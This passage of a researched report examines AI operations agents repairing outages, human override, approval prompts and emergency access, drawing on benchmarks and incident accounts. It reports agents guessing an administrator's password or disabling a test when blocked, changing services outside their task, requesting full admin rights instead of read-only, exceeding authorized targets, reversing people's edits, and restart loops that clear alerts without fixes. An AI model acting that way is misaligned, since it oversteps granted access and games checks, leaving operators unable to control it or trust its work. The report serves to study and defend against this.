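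Anthropic's use of an agent supports part of Tane's case. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an agent has been the first to respond for several months when the company's system for testing and releasing code fails. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening an employee reported that about 44 tests weren't running. The agent found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a setting that morning, and it advised that the change was safe to reverse. An engineer asked a colleague to reverse it, and the agent confirmed the recovery three minutes later.

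This is a company's favorable account of its own product, and a failure in that system mainly affects Anthropic's engineers, not its customers. The agent usually proposes a fix for an engineer to review and release, and written criteria, such as an error rate above 2% for five minutes, help determine when it calls someone. A separate agent, however, can expand or withdraw new features on its own. The account therefore supports using agents to investigate but offers little evidence on agents that make repairs without approval.

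### How well agents repair simulated outages

Researchers test operations agents by breaking a copy of an online service and giving the agent tools to investigate and repair it. In 2025, the top agent on the leaderboard for Microsoft's AIOpsLab, an early benchmark of this kind, used GPT-4 and solved 67% of the repair tasks, while four others solved between 27% and 55%. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest.

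Early benchmarks also had flaws that could make agents look better than they were. Clark and colleagues point out that in AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench, an agent could find the program causing the fault and turn it off. In ITBench, a simple loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of the 18 repair tasks because it cleared the alert without fixing the defect.

*ITBench-AA* (2026), a newer version of ITBench from Artificial Analysis and IBM, tests only diagnosis. A model receives the alerts, logs and settings from 59 incidents and must identify the components that caused each one. It gets no credit for an incident if it misses any of the causes, and it loses credit for blaming components that weren't responsible. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 46%. Longer investigations didn't guarantee better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps and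 scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps.

Clark and colleagues designed SREGym to avoid the earlier flaws. It has 90 problems on live simulated systems, including hardware faults and metastable failures, and it can add unrelated disturbances as distractions. It checks whether the system has recovered, not just whether the alert has cleared. The agents, using models from early 2026, correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of the problems and repaired 40% to 79%. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired the problem correctly in 61% of runs without distractions.

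The same agent got both right in only 28% of runs on the 13 problems of types missing from older benchmarks. Its result rose to 49% with distractions added, which suggests that 13 problems are too few for a precise score. In nine runs with a failing disk, no agent suggested checking the disk. In one metastable failure, a setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent blamed a network delay that didn't exist and never restarted the programs, although a restart was part of the fix.

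An agent can repair a system without understanding the fault. When the agents misdiagnosed the fault, they still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases, sometimes by trying one fix after another. One agent averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Repeated attempts can end an outage, but on a live system each failed attempt may leave a change that an engineer has to discover later.

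Tian and colleagues made the test harder by running many faults at once. Over an hour they introduced about 60 faults, with around six active at a time, and removed each after 4 to 12 minutes. The agent ran every two minutes and had to work out from the alerts what was wrong. Linking alerts to a fault, finding its cause and repairing it in time each earned a third of the credit.

The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules with no language model scored 33.5. Nearly all the points came from diagnosis. No agent repaired more than 2.3% of the faults before they ended, and the fixed rules repaired 2.4%. In one run, Claude Code found the affected service but tried three wrong changes before the right rollback, which came too late. Another agent fixed the same type of fault within a few minutes.

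These results don't show that the best agents available in December 2026 would do as badly. Tian and colleagues limited each run to less than $8, used mid-priced models, and included no human team for comparison. The pace was much faster than in a normal hour of operations. When one of the agents faced only five faults, it fully handled about 17% of them, compared with none in the longer test, though other conditions also differed.

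### When an agent's repair makes things worse

Hochstein's scenario requires an agent to do harm while trying to help, and this happened in several tests. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow requests when an agent acted with the number when nobody did. Users were worse off with the agent in six of the 18 combinations of agent and model. One of the six was less than 1% worse, which could easily be chance, but four were at least 24% worse. The fixed rules also left users 11% worse off.

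They also counted actions on services outside the area affected by the fault. One agent made 35% of its changes to those services with GPT-5.6 Luna and 22% with Kimi K2.5, while several other agents made none. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the test environment.

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of previously healthy services that repairs degraded. A model acting without checks degraded 25.6%, compared with 19.8% for hand-written rules. In the memory-leak tests, the model degraded 35%, because its restarts disrupted three other services. When software first simulated each repair and sent riskier ones to a person, the overall figure fell to 5.2%, but people then had to review 35% of the actions. This is weaker evidence, because the study tested only five kinds of fault on one test application, with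 a model about as capable as GPT-4.

Both tests suggest that agents can harm a system while repairing it, but they don't show that agents are much worse than the rules they would replace. A company that compares an agent only with an idealized engineer may overlook the damage its existing automation does.

### Do stuck agents ask for help?

Chen and colleagues tested the assumption that Tane's plan relies on. They gave eight models software bugs to fix and then blocked the work, for example by making the files read-only. In six kinds of blockage, the models could not continue the work without outside help. They could take up to 80 steps and could always stop and report that their work was unverified.

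The agents found enough evidence of the problem in 98.6% of these runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued until the limit. In 3.9% of runs, an agent attempted something unsafe after it had the evidence, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test.

When the researchers added a tool for calling a person and instructions on when to use it, only 6.7% of runs reached the limit, and unsafe attempts fell to 0.7%. Tane proposes giving agents such a tool, so these lower figures are the fairer test of his plan. The choice of model still mattered, with GPT-5.6 Terra asking for help in 94% of blocked runs and the smaller Qwen model in only 20%. On a separate set of tasks, a program that detected repeated failures and prompted the Qwen model to reconsider raised its requests for help from 16% to 43%.

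Asking too early is also a problem. In ten runs with the new tool, the agent gave up on temporary faults that would have cleared after another try. The requests explained well what was blocked, but 36% left out some of what the agent had already done or checked. In an outage, an engineer would need that information to avoid repeating or accidentally undoing the agent's work.

These blockages were unusually clear because a read-only file produces an error message. Agents do worse when they get no signal that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed and let them ask for it. Models that completed 75% to 89% of tasks with full information completed only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Training improved one model's judgment, so this weakness may not last.

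An agent repairing a live system may get even less warning. If it restarts the wrong service, the command succeeds and the outage continues, so the agent has no refused command to show that it is stuck. The real cause may be something it never examined. The evidence therefore supports Tane's view for obvious blockages, provided the model is good and can call someone. It gives more support to Hochstein's view for confident but mistaken repairs, which worry him most.

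Newer models may respect limits better. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A model could also stay within its authorized target and still not give way to an engineer working on the same target.

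### When a person and an agent work at the same time

The outage benchmarks have the agent work alone, so they leave out the situation that matters most for lockouts, in which an engineer has made a temporary fix or tells the agent to stop. A high score shows that the agent can repair a system, but not that an engineer could take over halfway through.

Simulations are also simpler than live systems in other ways. The services in Tian and colleagues' tests had 11 to 41 parts, far fewer than a large cloud company runs. No customers are harmed if the agent restarts the wrong part, and no colleagues give it conflicting advice. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that two studies of automatic repair in such controlled settings don't justify giving agents broad freedom on live systems.

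The closest evidence on shared control comes from graphic design. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim et al., 2026), ten professional designers worked on web pages while an agent edited the same pages. The agent sometimes reversed the designers' changes. It compared the page before and after each round of work but didn't record who made each change, so it couldn't tell the designers' edits from its own. The reversals resemble what Puppet did at Reddit, although the agent had no stored configuration to enforce.

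Designers who ran into this stopped stepping in while the agent was working. Engineers might also wait for an agent to finish during an outage, even though they still have every permission they need to step in. The delay could be just as long as if the system had locked them out.

Son and colleagues then built a version that tracked people's changes separately and revised its plan when those changes conflicted with it. Twelve designers used this version and worked alongside the agent in about a third of its tasks. The same idea could work for operations, where many systems already record which account made each change. It would fail if the agent used an engineer's account, because the record could not distinguish the agent's changes from the engineer's. Lost edits are also much less serious in design work, because a designer can take time to restore them without keeping customers waiting.

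Researchers could use their existing benchmarks to test the missing situation, in which a person intervenes while the agent is working. They could have the person make a temporary fix and record whether the agent keeps or undoes it. They could also have the person order the agent to stop in the middle of a failed repair and count how many more changes it makes.

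## Can automation be built to give way to its operators?

Engineers can build automation that leaves people time to step in and keeps their changes in place, and AWS and Microsoft already run systems that do some of this. A few measures have worked in real outages, while others only seem sensible in light of past failures. The most common safeguard for AI agents, asking a person to approve each action, has done badly in tests.

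| Measure | Failure it could have interrupted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the speed and size of changes | Reddit's autoscaler, 2016 | A similar limit worked at Azure in 2012 |
| Floor on remaining capacity | AWS's failover, 2025 | In use, without published results |
| Recorded override with an owner and expiry | Puppet at Reddit, 2016 | Partly in use, without published results |
| Agreed order of authority | MCAS on the 737 MAX | In use for moving traffic, without published results |
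| Running on the last good settings | Railway's lost routes, 2026 | Worked in outages at AWS and Azure |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions for agents | PocketOS, 2026 | Small test of narrow permissions; short life only recommended |
| Separate authority over backups | PocketOS, 2026 | Only recommended |
| Approval for actions that can't be undone | Kiro, 2025 | Approval prompts tested, with poor results |
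| Agent pauses when a person takes over | OpenClaw, 2026 | Only recommended |

### Slowing automation down

Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, the source of O'Reilly's account of the Reddit outage, proposes a software governor modeled on the device that kept steam engines from running so fast that they broke. The governor slows actions that are likely to interrupt service, such as shutting down servers, deleting data or blocking users' addresses. It also tracks recent actions, so a hundred small shutdowns count as one large one.

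Adding servers is usually safe, but it can become ruinously expensive. A company with a budget for a thousand rented servers might let its autoscaler reach that number quickly, then have a governor slow it more and more as it approaches two thousand. According to Devpath's *Governor*, an online lesson adapted from the book, the slowdown is meant to give people time to get involved, so the governor also has to alert them and show them what is happening.

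Limits on how much a tool can change, and how quickly, can also protect a system from operators' mistakes. On February 28, 2017, an AWS engineer tried to remove a few servers from the billing system of S3, the company's file storage service, and entered part of the command incorrectly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command removed so many servers that two other parts of S3 needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. Recovery took more than four hours. AWS then made the tool remove servers more slowly and blocked any removal that would take part of the system below its minimum capacity.

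After its 2025 outage, AWS announced a limit it calls velocity control, which caps how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. AWS did not give the size of the cap. The cap applies to each load balancer separately, so many of them acting on the same false signal could still remove a lot of capacity. AWS also planned to slow the work entering its network settings system as that system's queue grows.

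#### A false alarm

Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs 600 to handle its traffic. A faulty health check marks all 1,000 as broken, and automation removes broken servers without replacing them. If it is allowed to remove them all at once, the service goes down within seconds. Reddit's autoscaler did most of its damage in 16 seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert.

Now suppose the automation is allowed to remove only 50 servers, 5% of the original number, every ten minutes. It removes the first 50 immediately. After 70 minutes, 600 servers remain, which is just enough. The next removal, at 80 minutes, starts an overload, so engineers have 80 minutes to recognize the false alarm and stop the automation. OpenAI's engineers found the cause of their 2024 outage within minutes, so they would have had enough time. Google's took 76 minutes to find theirs in 2019, which would have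 left four minutes to stop the removals. Cloudflare's took more than two hours in 2025 and would have been too late.

#### A real fault

The same limit prolongs errors when the servers really are broken. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 are faulty and fail every request they receive. Without the limit, the automation would remove all 400 at once and the errors would stop, but with it, users would keep reaching faulty servers for 70 minutes.

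| Time | Faulty servers still in use | Requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before removals begin | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| 0 minutes | 350 of 950 | 37% |
| 20 minutes | 250 of 850 | 29% |
| 40 minutes | 150 of 750 | 20% |
| 60 minutes | 50 of 650 | 8% |
| 70 minutes | 0 of 600 | 0% |

The failed requests add up to almost 17 minutes of complete outage. If an engineer confirms the fault after 15 minutes and removes the other 300 faulty servers by hand, the loss falls to about five minutes. Operators therefore need a quick way to lift the limit.

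Microsoft's *Automatic instance repairs for Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets* describes a service that repairs at most 5% of a group's servers at once, or one at a time in groups of fewer than 20. Because the limit applies only to simultaneous repairs, the number of repairs per hour depends on how long each one takes. The service gives a new or recently changed server at least ten minutes to become healthy before repairing it. If replacements keep failing, the service suspends repairs, which is the right response when replacements share the original fault, as they did at Azure on leap day in 2012.

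### Setting a floor

If nobody responds, a speed limit only delays the damage. A floor stops the automation when capacity falls to a set level. In the example, a floor of 600 servers would have kept the service running however long the false alarm lasted. It would also have let the automation remove all 400 faulty servers at once, so on these numbers a floor works better than a speed limit.

The right floor is hard to choose. If traffic grows until the service needs 700 servers, a floor of 600 no longer prevents an overload. A more cautious floor of 750 would leave 150 faulty servers in use, and a fifth of requests would fail until someone stepped in. Adding a speed limit gives engineers some protection against a badly chosen floor.

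Floors can also stop a faulty release. AWS's *CodeDeploy instance health* gives the example of a company that installs new software on ten servers and requires 85% to stay healthy. Taking one server offline for the installation leaves 90%. If one installation fails while another server is offline, only 80% remain, so CodeDeploy fails the whole deployment. But a single server with an unrelated fault could block an urgent repair in the same way.

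Some load balancers ignore health checks when too few servers pass. AWS says its load balancer then sends traffic to every server as if all were healthy. By default this happens only when none pass, but customers can set a higher threshold. This helps if the health check is wrong, but sends users to broken servers if the check is right.

Kubernetes also becomes more cautious when many servers seem to fail together. It normally moves work off an unhealthy server, but in a location where most servers look unhealthy, it moves work more slowly in large clusters and stops moving it in small ones, according to Huawei Cloud's *Large Cluster Threshold*. The default threshold is 55% of servers, and a small cluster has 50 or fewer, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*. The rule would not help in the example with 400 faulty servers, because 40% is below the threshold.

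### Making an override last, and making it end

Reddit's engineers could have written in Puppet's configuration that the autoscaler should stay off until 6 PM, along with the reason and the name of the engineer responsible. Colleagues would then know whom to ask before changing the setting, and the expiry time would keep a temporary fix from staying in place after everyone had forgotten it. At GitHub in 2012, a pause left over from the previous day stopped a database server from copying current data.

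AWS requires an expiry time for a zonal shift, a command that moves an application's traffic away from one group of data centers. AWS's *Starting, updating, or canceling a zonal shift* explains that customers must choose a period between one minute and 72 hours, which they can extend later. They also enter a comment and confirm that they understand the shift will reduce capacity. If an outage outlasts the shift and busy engineers forget to extend it, traffic can return to the broken location, so a warning before the expiry would be useful.

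Azure lets operators protect individual servers from automatic repairs, so an engineer can examine a faulty machine before Azure deletes it. Microsoft warns that when Azure replaces an unprotected server, the new one follows the group's stored model, so any settings an engineer changed by hand on the old server are lost.

Automation can ignore a recorded exception, as Microsoft's did in 2021 with the key marked "retain". Engineers can test for this by setting an override and waiting for the automation to run.

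### Deciding whose command wins

When a person and a program give conflicting commands, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. The pilots' trim switches on the 737 MAX overrode MCAS, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. AWS's rule for zonal shifts gives the operator more lasting priority. According to AWS's *Precedence for zonal shifts*, a shift that a customer starts manually outranks one that AWS starts automatically. Both outrank deliberate fault experiments, and routine practice runs come last. Only one shift takes effect at a time, so if AWS's automation starts a shift while a manual one is in force, the automatic shift is listed as active but does not move any traffic.

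Automation that gives way to an operator may follow a command that is wrong or out of date. Suppose an engineer moves traffic away from location A, and an hour later location B fails. The automation correctly tries to move traffic away from B, but the engineer's earlier command overrides it. Users keep reaching B until someone cancels or changes the manual shift.

Ranking people above programs doesn't settle a conflict between two programs of equal rank, such as the Enactors that emptied DynamoDB's address record. Programs like these need a separate rule for which change takes effect.

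### Running without the control plane

Operators cannot issue an override while the control plane is down, so the best outcome is often for the system to keep doing what it was doing until they regain control. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains how AWS does this for rented servers. Each physical machine stores all the information it needs to direct the rented servers' network traffic. If the control plane fails, the machine may not receive updates about a new server or security rule, but existing connections keep working.

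This design has worked in real outages. Customers' existing servers ran normally during the AWS outage in 2025, and some Azure network gateways reconnected customers in September 2026 using stored settings. Railway's saved routes, by contrast, began to expire about 15 minutes after Google suspended its account. Keeping them longer would have helped the programs that Railway ran outside Google.

Relying on saved settings creates a security risk. If a company blocks an intruder while the control plane is down, machines running on saved settings may not receive the block. Engineers have to decide how long each saved setting should remain valid, and a period that suits a route to a website may be too long for an administrator's login.

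Spare capacity costs money too. In an example from AWS's *Zonal services*, an application needs six servers across three locations. It has to run nine, or 50% more, to survive the loss of one location without starting new servers. Running only six and starting replacements during an outage is cheaper, but starting them requires the control plane. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* warns that such recovery plans can fail when companies need them.

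### Restricting what an AI agent can do

A speed limit or a floor also works on an AI agent if the system that receives the agent's commands enforces it. A written instruction to the agent is not enough. Agents also need tighter permissions than a fixed program because they can write commands that nobody anticipated.

A narrow permission covers only the systems and actions a task requires, and a short-lived one expires soon afterwards. Either limit would probably have protected PocketOS. A token that expired after an hour, for example, would most likely have been useless by the time the agent found it. But an agent's permission can expire halfway through a repair, and the service that issues new ones may be down. During GitHub's February 2026 outage, a surge of work overwhelmed such a service.

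Agents don't reliably choose the narrowest permission a task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee requested read-only access to billing information and Claude, the company's model, tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action before it runs, blocked the attempt. In another session, auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and from making deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

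People will use narrow permissions if they are convenient. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that turns "Always Allow" into a limited grant, such as access to one project's files. The 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose the ordinary "Always Allow," which gave unrestricted use of a tool. The sample is small, and the study did not measure damage on live systems.

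The account an agent uses should not be able to delete or overwrite backups. To arrange this, the company has to pay for separate storage, protect a second set of credentials and make backups more often than PocketOS did. This recommendation comes from incidents, not experiments, but a company can check its own setup by trying to delete a test backup with the agent's credentials.

### Do people read approval prompts?

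Companies can also require a person's approval before an agent does something it can't undo. This helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve them without reading.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so asking them to check its decisions would have added almost nothing.

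The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so an engineer protecting a live database might be more careful than they were. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approvals but notes that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

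Better prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Some of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. For example, one request was to send an approved auditor a file that the agent had built from data the user had told it not to share.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
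|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact command details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing it is too uncertain to rely on. Half the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary work, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious. They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even with the best prompt.

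Field reports show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, prompts did not make the effects clear. For instance, a prompt may show a harmless-looking command to run a script but not what the script will do.

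One obvious way to reduce fatigue is to show fewer prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of an 84% drop in prompts from automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in a simulation that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The simulation's exact figures depend on an assumption about how quickly people tire, not on measurements of real users.

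Letting people set rules in advance may not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that went through despite exceeding the agent's task, a person had approved 133. This group's rate of blocking such actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action.

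It makes sense for a company to forbid an operations agent from taking some actions outright, rather than leave every choice to the engineer on duty. Where an action needs approval, the prompt should explain what the action will affect and whether anyone can undo it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend making reversibility clearer, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. They also caution against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Microsoft advises letting its operations agent act alone on the kinds of fix that people always approve, which carries this risk.

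Making an action reversible is safer than relying on approval. Railway's 48-hour delay before deletion protects a customer even if the engineer clicks "approve" without reading. Approval also slows urgent repairs, since someone may have to wake up and understand the fault before the agent can continue.

### Pausing an agent when a person takes over

An agent should stop changing a system once an engineer takes over, though it can keep reading logs and answering questions. The control plane could enforce this by rejecting the agent's changes to any service an engineer has claimed, such as the payment service. The agent would also give the engineer a list of everything it had changed. This rule would address Hochstein's scenario, in which an engineer has to work against an agent that is still attempting repairs.

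Pausing an agent immediately can leave a repair half finished. If the agent has taken ten servers out of service to restart them and has restarted only four, the engineer needs to know about the other six, and it may be safer to let the agent finish restarting them. The company also has to decide when the pause ends. The agent may resume while the engineer is still working if the pause expires automatically, but may otherwise stay paused long after the engineer has finished.

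Existing products have related features. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approvals after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This brings in a person when an agent keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it isn't triggered by an engineer already fixing the system. Under AWS's order of authority, automation gives way to a person, but only for moving traffic. The closest test of an agent adapting to someone working beside it is Son and colleagues' study of graphic designers, but that agent edited web pages rather than repairing a live service.

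## Does emergency access work when it is needed?

Limits on automation and rules about whose command takes priority help operators only if they can still log in. In case they can't, companies set up break-glass access, an emergency permission that bypasses normal checks and leaves a record, and out-of-band access, a way to reach equipment without the network or login system under repair. In several well-documented outages, these methods failed, usually because they depended on the systems that had broken or because too few people could use them.

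### A break-glass account, step by step

Suppose the online shop manages its staff accounts with Entra, Microsoft's login service, and its administrators confirm each login on their phones. A mobile network failure stops the confirmations, and none of them can get in. If the shop had followed Microsoft's current instructions, it would have a way around this:

1. The shop creates at least two emergency accounts with the Global Administrator role, which has very broad powers. The role is always active, so nobody has to approve it during an emergency. The accounts exist only in Microsoft's cloud and don't rely on the shop's own login servers.
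2. Each account has its own login method, different from the one administrators normally use. Microsoft recommends a passkey, which can be a small physical device. The shop keeps these devices in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorized people can reach them.
3. The shop exempts the accounts from its own rules that could block a login, such as one that admits only approved laptops. The passkey still protects them.
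4. When the phones fail, an authorized person takes a device from a safe and logs in from a designated secure computer.
5. Any login to an emergency account sends an alert to the other administrators.
6. Afterwards, a review team saves the logs, decides whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks what the person did. The account stays active, so the shop withdraws someone's access by taking them off the authorized list and changing the safe's combination.

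The always-active role prevents a lockout that can happen at companies where every administrator must request approval before using their powers. By default, only administrators with active powers can approve these requests, so if nobody's powers are active, no request can be approved.

Automation can disable an emergency account long before anyone needs it. The account has no owner and is rarely used, so a clean-up program could easily treat it as abandoned. Microsoft therefore requires that emergency accounts' credentials be exempt from expiry and automated clean-up. A new login requirement can also make an emergency account unusable. NVISO (2024), a security company, warned that from October 15 of that year Microsoft would require a second proof of identity from everyone logging in to its main administration sites, including through emergency accounts. An account with only a password could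 have passed every test before the requirement took effect and failed afterward.

Microsoft recommends testing emergency access accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes. On that schedule, a new login rule could block an account for almost three months before anyone noticed, so it makes sense to test after rule changes too.

### A route that shares nothing with the fault

An emergency account is useless without a connection to the system. For a router, out-of-band access might be a modem on another company's mobile network, wired to the router's maintenance port. An engineer connects to the modem and types commands as if standing next to the router.

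This arrangement can fail if it shares any part with the company's main network. If the modem uses the company's own mobile network, it goes down when that network does. If the router checks passwords with a central login server, the engineer can reach the router but can't log in when that server is unreachable. If the engineer has only the modem's name, they can't look up its address when the company's DNS is down. In 2021, a DNS failure left Facebook's engineers without many of their internal tools.

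Joyner, McCune and colleagues add in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, that emergency credentials can't come from the usual single sign-on service, because it may be down too. Deciding how long the credentials should last is harder. Suppose each one works for eight hours and engineers renew theirs at 9 AM. If an outage that stops renewals begins at 4 PM, they have one hour before they lose access. Credentials that last a week would solve this, but a thief could use a stolen one for up to a week.

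Google puts self-contained emergency services on racks of equipment in many locations. In a worldwide outage, engineers start with whichever racks they can reach and work outward. Joyner and colleagues acknowledge that separate groups may not know where they are needed most and may make inconsistent repairs, but they think this approach could still speed up recovery.

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, had no such independent route on July 8, 2022, when more than 12 million customers lost service for about 26 hours. The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's review for the CRTC, Canada's communications regulator. During an upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that held back routing information. The information flooded the core routers, which carried both phone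 and internet traffic, and they crashed because they had no limit on how much they would accept. (Optus's routers did have such a limit in 2023, and they disconnected themselves.)

Rogers's risk-scoring algorithm had made the mistake harder to catch. The company had rated the seven-stage upgrade high-risk, but the algorithm lowered the rating as earlier stages succeeded. By the sixth stage the rating was low, so the change didn't need a laboratory test or senior approval.

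| Time (EDT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:43 AM, July 8 | Staff delete the filter |
| 4:58 AM | Core routers can no longer process traffic |
| 5:30 AM | Incident manager starts a conference call |
| 6:00 AM | Technology chief warns rival companies of possible cyberattacks |
| 6:50 AM | Staff reach the network operations center |
| About 9:40 AM | Rogers sends other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites |
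| About 6:45 PM | Engineers identify the cause |
| 8:32 PM | Some customers have service again |
| 7:00 AM, July 9 | Stated end of the outage |

Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment remotely, but it ran over the same core routers. The operations center had no backup connection from another company. Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they had trouble contacting one another. The company had to send people to the routers.

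Lost access explains only part of the 14 hours it took to find the cause. Engineers had made several changes that night and could not tell which one to reverse. At first they concentrated on the core routers that had crashed, but the fault was in the routers flooding them. But they also lacked the error logs from the failed routers, which would probably have helped them look in the right place sooner.

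The recovery was orderly. Rogers let phones reconnect gradually, a precaution it had learned from an outage in April 2021, but it had not fully applied that outage's lessons to its core network. It has since built a separate management network, bought connections from other companies for its important sites, and given everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from other carriers. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), Rogers confirmed that it had implemented all the measures. This is the company's own assurance, which only a realistic drill or another core failure would test.

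### Google's smart cards, September 2012

Google kept emergency credentials in safes on two continents, but operators still struggled to use them when an internal password manager failed in 2012. Employees used the password manager to share secrets such as the WiFi password for the company's commuter buses. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the failure began on September 27, when Google emailed thousands of employees that the bus password had changed. So many people looked it up that the main copy of the password manager stopped responding. A load balancer sent the traffic to the second copy, which failed the same way. The service had run for five years without a failure, so the engineer on call had never dealt with one.

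Restarting the password manager required a smart card. Engineers in Australia had cards in a safe, but the combination was stored in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorized the combination to another safe and got a card out, but it produced an error. The Australian team then spent an hour opening its safe with a power drill, and its cards produced the same error. The team needed another hour to realize that the card was in the wrong way round, even though the reader showed a green light.

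The stored combination created a circular dependency that a written copy kept elsewhere would have removed. But most of the delay came after the team already had a card from California, so better storage alone would not have saved much time. One practice restart would probably have revealed both problems. Joyner and colleagues warn that "humans, rather than technology, may render breakglass tools ineffective", and they recommend making emergency tools as similar as possible to everyday ones. Google, for example, added an emergency mode to browser extensions its engineers already used.

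They apply the same idea to releasing software. They argue that an emergency release system should be the ordinary one with its speed limits raised, because engineers then test it every day. This works only while the ordinary system is running, so a company still needs a separate way to release software when it isn't.

Once operators get in, they also need to keep automation from undoing their changes. Software on Google's machines reverses changes made outside the normal tools, much as Puppet did at Reddit, so the emergency procedure should include how to pause that software.

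### OpenAI's two control plane failures

After its outage of December 11, 2024, OpenAI admitted that it had no way to guarantee access to an overloaded control plane. It promised break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach the control plane "in any circumstances".

OpenAI had faced a similar problem sixteen days earlier, on November 25. According to its *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024), a change to labels in its Kubernetes clusters made the networking software recalculate a large amount of data. Small clusters handled the load, but the control planes of three of the largest were overwhelmed. Errors peaked at 13% for paying ChatGPT users and 23% for business customers. Engineers moved work to other clusters by hand, which was harder because the control planes weren't responding. They then added control plane machines and removed some of the machines that did work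 for users, as they did again in December.

After the November incident, OpenAI blocked further label changes, froze some kinds of releases and planned to manage changes across its systems better. Its published list of fixes did not include emergency access to the control plane. The fixes were meant to prevent another bad change, but they did not stop the telemetry service in December. Both incidents came before OpenAI could have built the emergency access it promised, so neither shows whether that access works.

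In both cases, the engineers needed some of the control plane's capacity reserved for them, or a quick way to block other requests. A spare administrator account would not have been enough, because they already had permission to give commands.

### Cloudflare's recovery plan

Cloudflare's problem in late 2025 was closer to the one that emergency accounts are meant to solve. Its staff reach internal systems through its own security products, so a network outage can also cut them off from the tools they need to repair it. After the November and December outages, Cloudflare acknowledged that its access controls were right for protecting customers' data but had slowed its engineers during the outages.

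Cloudflare already had break-glass procedures, which let certain employees raise their own permissions in a serious incident. But only a handful of people could use them, and the procedures gave access to only some of the necessary tools. In a May 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare reported that it had reviewed the tools engineers need to see, debug and change its systems, and had built backup ways to authorize access to 18 key services. Small teams practiced first, and then the company held a drill on April 7 with more than 200 people.

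This repair is more convincing than a promise because many engineers have used the new routes. Cloudflare did not report how many of them got in, how long they took or what went wrong. How much the drill shows also depends on whether Cloudflare turned off the normal login system or just asked people to try the backup while everything else was working.

Emergency access has worked in other cases. Meta's engineers restarted a broken scheduler with a tool built for that purpose, and Cloudflare's R2 service recovered in February 2025 because one team had deeper access than the others.

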